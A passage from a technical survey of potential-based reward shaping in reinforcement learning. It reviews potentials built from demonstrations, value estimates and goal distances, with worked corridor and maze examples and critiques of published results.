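Wu and colleagues combined these potentials with TD3, but trained the actor to maximize the shaped critic's value plus Φ(s, a) instead of the critic's value alone. While the critic's output is still near zero, the actor therefore mostly imitates the demonstrator. A potential that depends only on the state could not guide the actor this way. The actor also trains on the demonstrated states, an advantage over plain TD3 that is separate from the shaping reward.

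Wu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robot tasks, inserting a peg in a hole and moving an object to a target, with near-optimal demonstrations and five runs per method. Plain TD3 never found the goal. Agents with the density potential learned both tasks, as did agents with the discriminator potential in all but one of the five runs. On a real robot arm, the discriminator potential produced a good peg-insertion policy in about 200 episodes, while plain TD3 failed again. Performance then dropped temporarily because the agent tried to straighten its path and began hitting the holder. Wu and colleagues warn that the designer has to tune how sharply the potential peaks around the data, since sharp peaks can trap the policy in a local optimum.

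### Learning from a poor demonstrator

The usual alternative to shaping is to imitate the demonstrator directly. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, and many methods add this objective to reinforcement learning with a fixed weight. If the demonstrations are poor, the two objectives conflict as long as that weight is above zero. Shaping with a fixed potential avoids this conflict in the long run.

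Wu and colleagues tested this on a simpler peg task. Their poor demonstrations lifted the peg too high and included bad actions in states on the best route. Both kinds of shaped agent still learned the optimal policy. Agents that combined TD3 with behavioural cloning succeeded with a task-reward weight of 0.01 but not with 0.0001.

Wang and colleagues tested D-Shape with demonstrations that ended at the wrong place, up to 12 steps from the true goal on the largest grid. It still reached the optimal return in every case. They also trained other agents with the distance to the demonstrator as a direct penalty. With a penalty weight of 1, these agents also reached the optimal return, but more slowly. With a weight of 25 and a poor demonstration, they could end up with a worse policy.

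An agent can therefore surpass a poor demonstrator, but that doesn't mean the demonstrations helped it. Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020), in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, trained a simulated two-legged runner with DDPG, a predecessor of TD3. They marked the positions of the knees and feet in a video by hand. For each body part, they divided 1 by the distance between its positions on the runner and in the video, and the potential was the sum of these values. This potential also flattens with distance. Moving a body part from five units away to four adds 0.05, while moving it from two to one adds 0.5. The potential grows without limit as the match becomes exact, although the theorem requires it to be finite.

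In an experiment by Malysheva and colleagues, an agent shaped with a video of a human runner ran twice as fast as the unshaped agent after 12 hours of training and was still ahead after 24. They had chosen the best of three videos and three distance formulas on the same task, so the comparison, which used five runs, somewhat favours shaping.

They then replaced the video with demonstrations from a weak runner, the unshaped agent after 12 hours of training. After 20 hours, the new agent ran more than twice as fast as its demonstrator. But after 12 hours it was only about as fast as the unshaped agent had been at that point, so the weak demonstrations had sped up early training little, if at all.

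Direct imitation can also work better than shaping when there are many good demonstrations. In Brys and colleagues' Cart Pole test, 5% of the demonstrator's moves were random. With the longest demonstrations, up to 4,096 steps, a decision tree trained to copy the demonstrator outperformed shaping. The tree smoothed out the random moves, whereas the similarity potential gave them the same high values as the good ones.

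### Work since 2025

Some recent work uses demonstrations to change the reward without a potential. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, tries adding a constant 2 to the reward for demonstrated actions. No later term cancels this bonus, so it can change which policy is best.

Similarity potentials now also serve as a baseline for newer methods. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Expert Factors*, train PPO to write formulas that predict stock returns, one symbol at a time, with expert formulas as demonstrations. They identify three problems with distance-based potentials in this setting:

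- With γ below 1, the agent tends to finish its formulas too early.
- Two formulas can look alike and mean different things, or look different and mean the same.
- The distance between two symbols' code numbers has little to do with their meaning.

The first problem may not come from the potential, since discounting a reward that arrives only at the end favours short formulas even without shaping. The other two come from the distance measure. Zhao and colleagues instead reward partial formulas for containing exact pieces of expert formulas. They report that this improves the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes by 9.29% over existing potential-based methods.

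In robotics, *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also moves away from comparing raw states. Its system, FLORA, learns a potential from five video demonstrations. It tracks points on the gripper and the objects in three dimensions and records their relative positions. A language model writes a short program that turns these positions into a progress score, and a separate search tunes the program's numbers to fit the demonstrations. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier reward model that needed over 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks such as folding a T-shirt.

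They report that policies learned faster than with vision-language reward models in tests on eight simulated tasks and three tasks with a real arm. The same potential worked without retraining when they changed the camera angle, the positions or the objects. The method addresses states far from the data by changing the representation so that a new scene can look much like a demonstrated one.

Xu and colleagues also object to potential-based shaping itself. If a robot lifts an object and drops it at the last moment, its shaping rewards add up to almost the same total as if it had never grasped the object. They call this "potential collapse" and add milestones that let the agent keep credit for partial progress. The collapse is a direct result of telescoping, and both attempts did fail the task. Xu and colleagues claim that their milestones preserve the optimal policy. But exact shaping cannot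 reward one failed attempt more than another from the same starting state, so if the milestones do this, the claim must depend on further assumptions about the task or the size of the bonus.

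## Potentials built from value estimates

The optimal value function V* is the natural target for a potential, because Zou and colleagues proved that with Φ = V*, an agent can pick the best action using only the next expected shaped reward. But nobody can know V* before learning, as Okudo and Yamada (2021) point out in *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation*, so designers use an estimate. It can come from earlier tasks, logged data, an imperfect expert, or the agent's own partly trained critic.

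### Values from earlier tasks

Zou and colleagues train one network on a sample of tasks from a family, such as mazes with different maps, and use its values as the potential in new tasks from that family. The network is a dueling DQN, which computes each action's value by adding a separate number for that action to a state value V(s). They subtract the largest of these numbers from each of them, so that V(s) equals the highest action value and can serve directly as the potential.

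V* is unavailable for the training tasks too, so the method copies the shared network for each sampled task, improves the copy with one gradient step on that task, and moves the shared network's outputs toward those of the copies. This is a form of meta-learning, in which training on many tasks prepares a network to learn new ones quickly. In a new task, the designer can freeze V and use it to compute shaping rewards for any learner, even one with different actions. If the actions are the same, the agent can instead start from the whole network and keep updating it, including the potential.

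Zou and colleagues tested both options on Cart Pole, with pole lengths that varied by a factor of 20. On 40 new pole lengths, agents that started from the whole network and used the shaping rewards reached the maximum score after four gradient updates, compared with eight for agents that started from the same network without shaping. The frozen potential also sped up newly initialized DQNs, as well as DDPG agents that could push the cart with any force, although the training tasks had allowed only two fixed pushes. The results were similar on grid mazes, after training on 800 empty maps or 4,000 maps with obstacles. These comparisons exclude the experience used to train the potential, so the method saves experience overall only if there are enough new tasks to solve.

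It also helped that the network's input in the mazes showed the map and the goal. Without that information, a single potential has to average over the family. Suppose the corridor's goal is past state 2 half the time and past state 0 the other half. The optimal values of states 0, 1 and 2 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the first case and 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in the second, so the averages are 0.905, 0.9 and 0.905. This potential is almost flat and favors neither direction from the middle.

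### Looking less far ahead

Even when there is only one task, the designer may have logged data from earlier policies or from a suboptimal expert. A network trained on the recorded returns gives a rough estimate of V*, often called a heuristic and written h. Using h as an ordinary potential doesn't make full use of it, because a standard learner still estimates the sum of rewards over the full horizon, even though the next shaped reward is enough to rank the actions if h is accurate.

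Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, shape the reward with h and then have the agent maximize only the next k shaped rewards. Their paper uses costs, but in terms of rewards the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1)r_(k−1) + γ^k h(s_k) − h(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel as usual, but h(s_k) remains, and s_k depends on the agent's actions. At k = 1, the agent chooses the action with the highest next shaped reward. Sun and colleagues show that AggreVaTe, an imitation-learning method, already does this. As k grows, the problem approaches the original one. Sun and colleagues credit Ng's 2003 dissertation with a closely related idea, that a potential close to V* allows a lower discount factor with little loss.

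With the swapped potential of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the agent's choice in state 0 depends on k. At k = 1, it prefers the wall, as the table learner did after one try of each action. At k = 2, it goes forward, because two steps forward score 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729, while the best alternative ends in state 0 and scores 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.486. Both scores omit the common term −h(s₀).

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon with a discount instead of a cutoff. Their method, HuRL, trains the agent on the reward

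r + (1 − λ)γh(s')

with discount λγ, where λ is between 0 and 1. The lower discount removes part of the future from the return, and the extra reward puts h in its place. At λ = 1, this is the original problem. At λ = 0, the agent only compares r + γh(s') across actions.

This is potential-based shaping in another form. Treat the new problem as a task in its own right, with discount λγ, and shape it with h. The reward becomes

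r + (1 − λ)γh(s') + λγh(s') − h(s) = r + γh(s') − h(s),

which is the ordinary shaped reward for the original task. By the invariance theorem, this last step doesn't change the best policy. HuRL therefore has the same optimal policies as ordinary shaping with h followed by a reduction of the discount from γ to λγ, the same combination that produces GAE when h is the critic. What can change the optimal policy is the lower discount, which no longer matches the γ in the shaping terms.

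HuRL's form has the practical advantage of keeping the new values within the range of returns possible in the original task, provided that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and h stays within that range. Subtracting h(s) would shift the values. HuRL requires the learner to act well in every state it reaches, not only in the starting states, because a heavily discounted return from the start depends very little on later decisions. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning meet this requirement.

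With the swapped potential in the corridor, the best policy under HuRL stays at the wall forever if λ is below about 0.25 and goes to the goal if λ is higher. Shortening the horizon therefore makes the problem easier but gives up policy invariance.

### What an inaccurate value estimate costs

Cheng and colleagues split the agent's loss compared with the optimal policy into two parts. The regret is the loss from solving the modified problem imperfectly, and the bias is the loss from solving the modified problem instead of the original. Let ε be the largest error of h in any state, after adding whatever constant to h makes that error smallest. They prove that the bias is at most

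((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))² ε.

This bound is loose because it still gives ε at λ = 1, where the bias is zero. An earlier line of their proof simplifies to a tighter bound, 2γ(1 − λ)ε/(1 − γ). The table compares the two at γ = 0.99.

| λ | Effective horizon in steps, 1/(1 − λγ) | Published bias bound | Tighter bias bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000ε | 198ε |
| 0.9 | 9 | 119ε | 19.8ε |
| 0.95 | 17 | 35ε | 9.9ε |
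| 0.99 | 50 | 4ε | 2ε |
| 1 | 100 | ε | 0 |

Errors in h can cause large losses at short horizons. Sun and colleagues construct a task in which the one-step policy loses an amount on the order of γε/(1 − γ), or 99ε here, so the tighter bound at λ = 0 can't be much too pessimistic in general. For k steps, they prove a loss on the order of γ^k ε/(1 − γ^k), which is about 9.5ε at k = 10 and 1.5ε at k = 50. This result assumes that a single policy is best over the next k steps from every state. Such a policy may not exist, because the best action can depend on how many of the k steps remain.

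These are worst cases, and how h ranks competing next states often matters more than how accurate its values are. The imperfect potential of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 is off by up to 0.31, but looking one step ahead with it still gives the optimal action in all three states. Cheng and colleagues give another example, a chain of ten states, in which they compare the values of a random policy and a short-sighted policy as heuristics. The random policy earns less than the short-sighted one from the starting state, but its values rise in the same direction as V*. At λ = 0.5, HuRL finds the optimal policy with the random policy's values but not with the short-sighted policy's.

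Accepting this bias gives the agent a problem that takes less experience to solve. Cheng and colleagues cite results in which the experience needed grows at least with the square of the horizon. If it grew exactly with the square, cutting the horizon from 100 steps to 17 would reduce it by a factor of about 35.

Value estimates can also reduce the amount of experience an agent needs, called its sample complexity, without any change to the discount. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) studied how shaping affects sample complexity, and Adamczyk and colleagues cite it for the connection between shaping and bounds on the value function. Such bounds can help an agent rule out actions. Suppose h is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the corridor, and the designer knows only that each number is within 0.05 of the true value. From state 1, stepping forward is then worth at least 0.9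 × 0.95 = 0.855, and stepping back at most 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.774. Once the agent has seen where both actions lead, it can rule out stepping back. In state 0, going forward is worth at least 0.765 and hitting the wall at most 0.774, so the agent still has to explore both. However, a network trained on logged returns has no guaranteed limit on its error.

### Why underestimates are safer

Logged data rarely cover every state, and a network can greatly overestimate the value of states it has never seen. With a shortened horizon, the agent may seek out such a state because h is high there, and the lower discount factor gives less weight to the lower-than-predicted rewards that follow. Underestimating a state away from the best route does no harm, since the agent has no reason to go there.

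Cheng and colleagues formalize this with what they call an *improvable* heuristic. In every state, at least one action must satisfy

r + γh(s') ≥ h(s)

on average over next states. In terms of shaping, every state must have an action whose expected shaped reward is not negative. The imperfect potential in the corridor passes this test. The swapped one fails it in state 0, where the two shaped rewards are −0.15 and −0.06. The value function of any policy passes, as does h = 0 when rewards are never negative.

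For an improvable heuristic, the bound on the bias depends only on how far h underestimates V* along the optimal policy's path. Not every improvable heuristic is useful. For example, h = 0 is improvable but has a large error on that path and provides no guidance. Cheng and colleagues show that some pessimistic methods for learning from logged data, which deliberately give low values to states the data covers poorly, produce improvable heuristics. They add that these methods don't yet scale reliably to complex inputs.

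### Tests of shortened horizons

Sun and colleagues learned h from expert demonstrations and tested their method on continuous control tasks. They report that it needed less experience than a standard policy-gradient method with GAE and learned much better policies than AggreVaTeD, a policy-gradient version of AggreVaTe, when h was imperfect.

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL with SAC on five simulated robot tasks, using 30 runs per method. In four of the tasks, they recorded episodes from policies saved at different stages of earlier training and trained a network to predict the returns. The agents also started from a policy cloned from the same data. HuRL learned faster than SAC with the same cloned policy, although the gain on HalfCheetah was small and HuRL may have settled on a worse policy on Swimmer. In the fifth task, a robot arm had to reach a target and received a penalty of 1 for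 every time step it was not there. HuRL learned this task quickly with a hand-written heuristic based on distance, while SAC struggled.

Ordinary shaping with the same heuristics did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues say this is because shaping gives SAC no signal that a shorter horizon would be enough, and because it changes the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive. The change in scale could explain much of the failure in the reaching task, where the heuristic multiplied the distance by 100. The comparison also favors HuRL somewhat, because Cheng and colleagues tuned its λ schedule separately for each task.

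Two further tests support the horizon explanation. Lowering the discount without a heuristic did not help, so the information in h was useful. On Hopper, the one-legged jumping robot, performance dropped when λ was above 0.98, so the shorter horizon helped as well. HuRL is designed to return to the original problem by raising λ to 1 during training, but the best schedule on Hopper kept λ close to 0.95 throughout. Those agents never returned to the original objective, so they learned faster without a guarantee that the best policy stayed the same.

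### The agent's current estimate as the potential

If there are no earlier tasks or logged data, the agent still has its own critic. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, or BSRS, Adamczyk and colleagues use

Φ(s) = ηV(s),

where V(s) is the highest action value the network currently predicts in s, and η sets the scale. They need to change only one line of code in an agent such as DQN. The potential changes whenever the network does, and they prove that no fixed potential would produce the same updates.

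With this potential, the learning target for an action becomes

r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)V(s').

Their convergence proof covers tables in which every entry moves all the way to its target at each update. Such an update multiplies the largest error by at most |η| + γ|1 + η|. This factor is below 1, so that errors are certain to shrink, if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The values then converge to V*/(1 + η) and the potential to ηV*/(1 + η). (The theorem as printed leaves out the factor η in the potential, but the proof includes it.)

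At γ = 0.99, the upper limit for η is about 0.005, so the final potential would be at most half a percent of V*. In the Atari experiments, the best overall η was about 2, or 400 times the limit. At that value, the final potential would be two-thirds of V*, but the proof does not show that an agent reaches it.

The corridor suggests why such large values can still work. In state 2, the target for entering the goal is 1 − ηV(2). With η = 2 and full updates from zero, the estimate goes to 1, −1, 3 and −5, and its magnitude keeps growing. If each update moves the estimate only a tenth of the way to the target, it goes to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.219 and settles at 1/3, the value the formula predicts. With a tabular value function and a fixed policy, the estimates converge for every η above −1 if the steps are small enough. Deep networks also take small steps, but this argument doesn't cover their shared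 weights or a changing policy.

The same reasoning may explain why, contrary to Adamczyk and colleagues' expectations, BSRS helped only when they computed the potential with the network being trained, not with the target network. With the target network, the term −ηV(s) stays fixed until the agent next copies its weights, so a network that fits its targets well in the meantime makes close to the full updates that diverge. With the network being trained, the term changes along with the estimate and keeps it from overshooting.

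### Rescaled learning or new information

BSRS takes its potential from the critic's own predictions, which makes it unclear what the shaping adds. Adamczyk and colleagues answer this first for an agent that learns only state values. Its TD error under BSRS is

r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − (1 + η)V(s) = (1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − V(s)].

The bracketed term is an ordinary TD error with the reward divided by 1 + η, and the factor in front acts as a higher learning rate. An unshaped learner with a learning rate of 0.3 and a goal reward of 1/3 would produce the same sequence in state 2 (0.1, 0.17, 0.219).

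DQN learns action values, and for these the bracket contains one more term,

η/(1 + η) × [Q(s, a) − V(s)].

Adamczyk and colleagues describe this term as regularization of the advantage, but it has the opposite sign from usual regularization, which pulls a quantity toward zero. For any action the network ranks below the best, Q(s, a) − V(s) is negative, so the term lowers that action's value further. This is consistent with the limit they give, in which state values shrink by a factor of 1 + η while the gaps between actions keep their original size.

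This could help a network that has trouble with small action gaps. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, stepping forward was worth 0.5 and stepping back 0.490, a difference of 2%. With η = 2, the values become about 0.167 and 0.157. The gap is still 0.010, but it is now 6% of the higher value, so a network with the same percentage error is less likely to choose the wrong action.

A gain from BSRS could come from a higher learning rate, smaller rewards or relatively larger action gaps rather than from added information. Testing an unshaped DQN with a retuned learning rate and reward scale would help separate these explanations, but the Atari experiments used DQN with its standard settings as the baseline.

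### Results on Atari and continuous control

Adamczyk and colleagues trained DQN on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each. They tried six non-zero values of η between 0.5 and 10, with five runs per game and setting, and compared the best of the six with the unshaped agent. BSRS improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games, including five where it improved by more than 100%, and lowered it in six games. The median human-normalised score, where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, rose from 45% to 60%.

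Choosing the best η for each game from the same five runs used to measure improvement inflates the number of games that appear to improve. If η had no effect, the unshaped agent would have the highest of the seven average scores in only about one game in seven, or six of the 40, so the number of games that BSRS harmed is not evidence that it is safe. The overall curves are better evidence, since performance rose up to an η of about 2 and fell beyond it.

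They also tried BSRS with TD3, using the value of the actor's chosen action as V(s). BSRS improved learning on Pendulum, a simple balancing task, over 20 runs and a wide range of η. On Hopper the gain was small enough that it could be noise, and on Humanoid they found no significant gain. In a table-based test on a 7 × 7 grid with γ = 0.8, the best η was about three times the proven limit and reduced the number of updates needed by roughly 20%.

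In the corridor, BSRS would not help the agent find the goal for the first time. A value table that starts at zero stays at zero until the first reward arrives, so the potential does too. A new network's outputs are not exactly zero, but before any reward they contain no information about where the goal is.

### Estimates that learn faster than the critic

A potential learned during training can help if it learns from experience faster than the critic does. SARSA-RS, a method by Grześ and Kudenko that Okudo and Yamada build on, groups states into a few large blocks and learns a value for each block. It uses these values as the potential for an ordinary learner that distinguishes all the states. In a corridor of 100 states, one-step bootstrapping takes about 100 passes to carry the goal's value back to the start, while the block values take about ten passes if there are ten blocks.

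The designer has to define the blocks, which is hard when states are images. Okudo and Yamada instead ask people for a short ordered list of subgoals. The agent moves to the next block whenever it achieves the next subgoal, so two subgoals give three blocks. Ten people without expertise in choosing subgoals provided two for each of two navigation tasks, and five others provided subgoals for a pick-and-place task with a robot arm. They report faster learning than the methods they compared against in all three tasks. The speedup comes partly from people's knowledge of the task, since their subgoals already split it into useful stages.

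Chen and Schomaker (2025), in *APF+*, estimate how promising a state is from the results of whole episodes. Their method stores past episodes and calls the best 20% by total reward good and the rest bad. It then samples equal numbers of both and counts how often each state appears. With N_g appearances in good episodes and N_b in bad ones, the target for the potential is

(N_g − N_b)/(N_g + N_b).

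Suppose a good episode in the corridor visits states 0, 1 and 2 once each, while a bad one visits state 0 four times and state 1 twice. The targets for the three states are then −0.6, −0.33 and 1. They increase toward the goal after a single success, when one-step bootstrapping has changed only the value of state 2, but they do not estimate the return.

Few Atari images repeat exactly, so Chen and Schomaker first train an encoder to compress each image to 260 numbers. One half of the encoder reproduces mostly the background, and the other half reproduces what the first misses, such as moving characters. A second network predicts the potential from the compressed images. They combine this potential with a dueling DQN on 20 games, with five runs of 30 million frames per game.

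| Encoder for the potential | Games better than without shaping | Similar | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| ST-DIM, an earlier learned encoder | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Selected values from the game's memory | 14 | 2 | 4 |

The table compares rewards in the last third of training. In the first third, the agent with the paper's own encoder was ahead in only eight games, which the paper attributes to the small number of past episodes available by then.

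The statistics are weaker than they look. Chen and Schomaker report p = 0.021 for 14 wins in 20 games, but that is the probability of 15 or more wins by chance. The probability of 14 or more is 0.058, or 0.006 if the three ties are left out. The comparisons within games are a bigger concern. Some of their p-values are below 10⁻²⁰⁰, which five runs per method could not produce, so the tests must treat episodes from the same run as independent. This can make chance differences between a few runs look highly significant.

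The evaluation also excluded Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two games with very sparse rewards, because neither the proposed method nor the baselines learned an effective policy for either. If every stored episode has the same score, dividing them into good and bad is arbitrary, and the potential can only reflect which states those episodes visited.

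## Potentials built from distance to a goal

If the task is to reach a known state, the agent's distance from that state can serve as a potential even before the first success, when the agent's value estimates are no help. The usual choice is minus the distance, Φ = −d, which rises as the agent approaches and is zero at the goal. How well this works depends on how distance is measured. Straight-line distance ignores walls, while the number of steps the agent needs accounts for them but has to be computed or learned.

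### A dead end next to the goal

Adding a wall between state 2 of the corridor and the goal makes states 1 and 2 a dead end. From state 0, the agent now has to step up into a parallel passage, follow it for three steps and step down into the goal, which takes five steps in total. State 2 is still next to the goal in a straight line, but the shortest path from it to the goal is now seven steps.

The table compares two potentials at γ = 0.9. The straight-line distance counts horizontal and vertical steps as if there were no walls.

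| Move | Straight-line distance | Shaping term | Steps needed | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 to 1, into the dead end | 3 to 2 | 1.2 | 5 to 6 | −0.4 |
| State 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 1.1 | 6 to 7 | −0.3 |
| State 2 back to 1 | 1 to 2 | −0.8 | 7 to 6 | 1.6 |
| State 1 back to 0 | 2 to 3 | −0.7 | 6 to 5 | 1.5 |
| State 0 up into the passage | 3 to 4 | −0.6 | 5 to 4 | 1.4 |

With the straight-line potential, the agent is rewarded for entering the dead end and penalized for taking the only route to the goal. Telescoping cancels the reward for the detour, but only partly by the time the agent leaves the dead end. The agent earns 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 2.19 by walking to state 2 and loses 1.16 by walking back, which leaves it 1.03 ahead. It then sets out for the goal four steps late, which reduces the value of the shaping rewards on that route from 3 to 0.9⁴ × 3 = 1.97. The total is 3, or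 −Φ(s₀), with or without the detour. At γ = 1, the agent earns 2 on the way in and loses 2 on the way out.

The detour can still waste a lot of training. After trying each action once, a tabular learner walks to state 2 and keeps bumping into the wall, because each bump gives a reward of 0.1 and a step back gives −0.8. Until the learner finds the goal, more experience can only erase this preference, since all paths that never reach the goal have the same shaping total. It then wanders as aimlessly as it would have without shaping.

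This fits the lava experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, where the shortest-path potential helped but the straight-line potential did not. They cite a similar result by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), who trained PPO agents in mazes.

### When the agent keeps the reward for getting close

A dead end is a bigger problem if the agent keeps the reward it got for approaching the goal. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied agents that receive 1 for ending an episode at the goal and minus the distance to it for ending anywhere else. At γ = 1, the shaping terms add up to the same distance penalty, apart from a constant, if the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero.

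In the maze, ending in state 2 scores −1, ending in state 0 scores −3 and ending in the first square of the passage scores −4. The only way to score higher than −1 is to go nearly all the way round, so any small change to the policy lowers the score, which makes state 2 a local optimum.

Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start toward the same goal and scores each partly by how far it ends from the other. Unless an attempt reaches the goal, its score is

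min(0, d(s, s_sib) − d(s, g)),

where s is its final state, s_sib is the other attempt's final state and g is the goal. Suppose one attempt ends in state 2. The other now scores −1 for ending anywhere in the dead end, in state 0 or in the first three squares of the passage. It scores 0 for the square above the goal and 1 for the goal, so state 2 no longer has any advantage. The method also usually leaves the closer attempt out of the policy update if it failed, since that attempt probably ended near a local optimum.

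In a continuous two-dimensional maze, PPO with the plain distance reward failed in all five runs, while PPO with Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five. Hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts with the states they reached as the goals, succeeded in one of five runs.

Distance rewards can also create local optima in tasks without walls. In one such task, the agent switched pixels on a 13 × 13 grid to match a picture, and the distance was the number of wrong pixels. Early in training, switching a pixel on usually increased that number, so agents with the plain distance reward learned not to switch any on. Sibling Rivalry solved this task too, but it requires control over the starting state, and in the longest U-shaped mazes its success depended heavily on the threshold for including the closer attempt.

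### Counting steps from experience

Step distance avoids the dead end, but in most environments the designer can't calculate it. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) estimates it by regression. The method runs the current policy, picks two states from the same episode, and trains a network to predict how many steps apart they were. A 100-step episode contains 5,050 such pairs, so the network gets plenty of data without any reward.

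The learned distances count the steps the current policy takes, not the fewest possible. In the maze, an agent that moves in random directions needs 100 steps on average to reach the goal from state 0, 108 from state 1 and 88 from the first square of the passage. The shortest routes take 5, 6 and 4 steps. Distances learned from this agent would be far too long but would still get shorter toward the goal. Short episodes bias learned distances toward zero, because two states in the same episode can't be recorded as further apart than the episode is long.

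Counting only pairs of states that the agent visited creates a subtler bias. Hartikainen and colleagues give the example of a choice between a two-step route that may fail halfway and a three-step route that always works. Failed attempts contribute no pair that ends at the goal, so the risky route counts as two steps however often it fails. With the negative of this distance as the potential and γ = 0.9, the shaping reward would be 1.1 for the first step on the risky route and 0.2 for the first step on the safe one.

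Hartikainen and colleagues instead give the agent a reward at every step equal to the negative of its distance to the goal, so it is penalized for as long as it stays far away. They tested this on a real robot hand that learned to turn a valve 180 degrees using small camera images. An operator specified the goal by picking a preferred state from recent episodes, ten times in all. After eight hours, the hand performed about as well as one trained with a hand-designed reward.

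In a simulated version, the learned distance worked whether the agent received a compact description of the state or images. A reward of −1 per step with relabelled goals worked only with the compact description. Learning the distance by bootstrapping instead of regression failed with both.

### Limiting the change per step

Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, learn a distance without counting steps. They train a network f to give a high value to the goal and low values to the states the agent visits, and penalize it whenever f changes by more than 1 in a single step. Under this limit, f can differ by at most 5 between state 0 and the goal, because the shortest route between them is 5 steps. Training pushes the values as far apart as the limit allows, so f approaches minus the number of steps to the goal, plus a constant.

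Their first test was a grid where the agent had to walk around a room to find its door. With rewards from f, it learned to reach the goal within 100 updates. None of the other methods learned to do so, even with up to five times as much experience. One of them estimated distances by regression, much as Hartikainen and colleagues do.

They also trained TD3 agents with relabelled goals on four simulated robot-arm tasks, with six runs each. On three of the tasks, agents learned faster with rewards from f than with the sparse reward, even though they received no task reward. But rewards from f did no better than the straight-line distance, which is proportional to the number of steps in these tasks. This suggests that a learned step distance is worth using only when obstacles or image inputs make the straight-line distance unreliable.

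### Distances from video

*VIP* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) learns a distance from Ego4D, a large collection of videos of people, before the robot does anything. A network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their embeddings. Training treats each clip as an attempt to reach its last frame, with a reward of −1 per frame until then, and adjusts the embeddings so that the negative of the distance to the last frame behaves like a value function. This training doesn't require action labels.

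The designer then gives the robot a picture of the goal. A planner that searched for action sequences using the distance to this goal solved about 30% of the test tasks, and about 45% with more search. With other pretrained embeddings, more search gave worse results, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the planner exploiting errors in the reward.

### Which of these rewards are potential differences

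| Source | Reward in the experiments | Departure from exact shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Trott and colleagues | −d at the end of a failed episode | The final potential stays in the return |
| Hartikainen and colleagues | −d(s) at every step | Not a difference |
| Durugkar and colleagues | f(s') minus a constant | Not a difference |
| Ma and colleagues | d(s) − d(s') | No γ and no separate task reward |
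| Khabibullaev and Dandekar | Task reward + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | None |

The only exact term in the table uses a computed distance. The experiments with learned distances test them as rewards, so they give less evidence about how well they would work as potentials. Durugkar and colleagues give the exact form, γf(s') − f(s), and remark that it also works well, but they chose the simpler reward to reduce variance. For the term to be exact, a designer would also have to subtract the goal's value from f, so that the potential is zero at the goal.

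Ma and colleagues point out that their reward equals an exact shaping term plus −(1 − γ)d(s'). With γ = 0.99, an agent at distance 10 therefore loses 0.1 per step. They correctly say that the shaping preserves the optimal policy, but that policy is optimal for staying close to the goal image in the embedding. If the embedding does not distinguish a fully shut drawer from one slightly open, the policy will not either. If there were a separate task reward and d(s') were multiplied by γ, the same distance could serve as an exact potential, and such an error would only slow learning.

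### Goals the agent has never reached

Before the agent first reaches the goal, its episodes contain no pair of states that ends there, so a network trained by regression on those episodes has to extrapolate the distance to the goal. Hartikainen and colleagues warn that their distance is only meaningful for states like those in the training data, and they choose goals from states the agent has already visited. The agent travels to the most promising of these and explores from there.

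Durugkar and colleagues claim that their method does not need an earlier success, because training raises f at the goal whether or not the agent has been there. Training also lowers f wherever the agent spends its time. This would gradually remove the agent's reason to stay in the dead end, which may be why the method worked in the room. However, the limit of 1 on how much f can change per step applies only to moves the agent has made. Until those moves form a complete route, f at the goal need not reflect the number of steps to get there, and the network may well extrapolate along the straight line.

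A distance learned from videos of people doesn't require the robot to have visited any states, and neither does a progress score from a language model. But both may be inaccurate in scenes that don't resemble the training data.

### Actions that cannot be undone

In the maze, every move is reversible, so the distance between two squares is the same in both directions. Many tasks have moves that can't be undone. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, one push can trap a box in a corner permanently. Getting from the position before the push to the position after it takes one step, but there is no way back. A symmetric distance, such as the one in *VIP*, assigns the same number to both directions, so it could make a position with a box stuck near its target look nearly solved.

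*Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban* (Yang, Preuss and Plaat, 2021) uses A* search to find the number of steps left in each position, and takes the negative of this number as the potential. A policy-gradient agent was trained on 100 puzzles with one box, 100 with two and 60 with three, with five runs each. Shaping made learning about four times faster with one box. With two or three boxes, the shaped agents learned to solve the puzzles within 50,000 training steps, while the unshaped agents solved about a fifth of them. But the search has to solve every position it scores, so this potential is available only for puzzles that a program can already solve.

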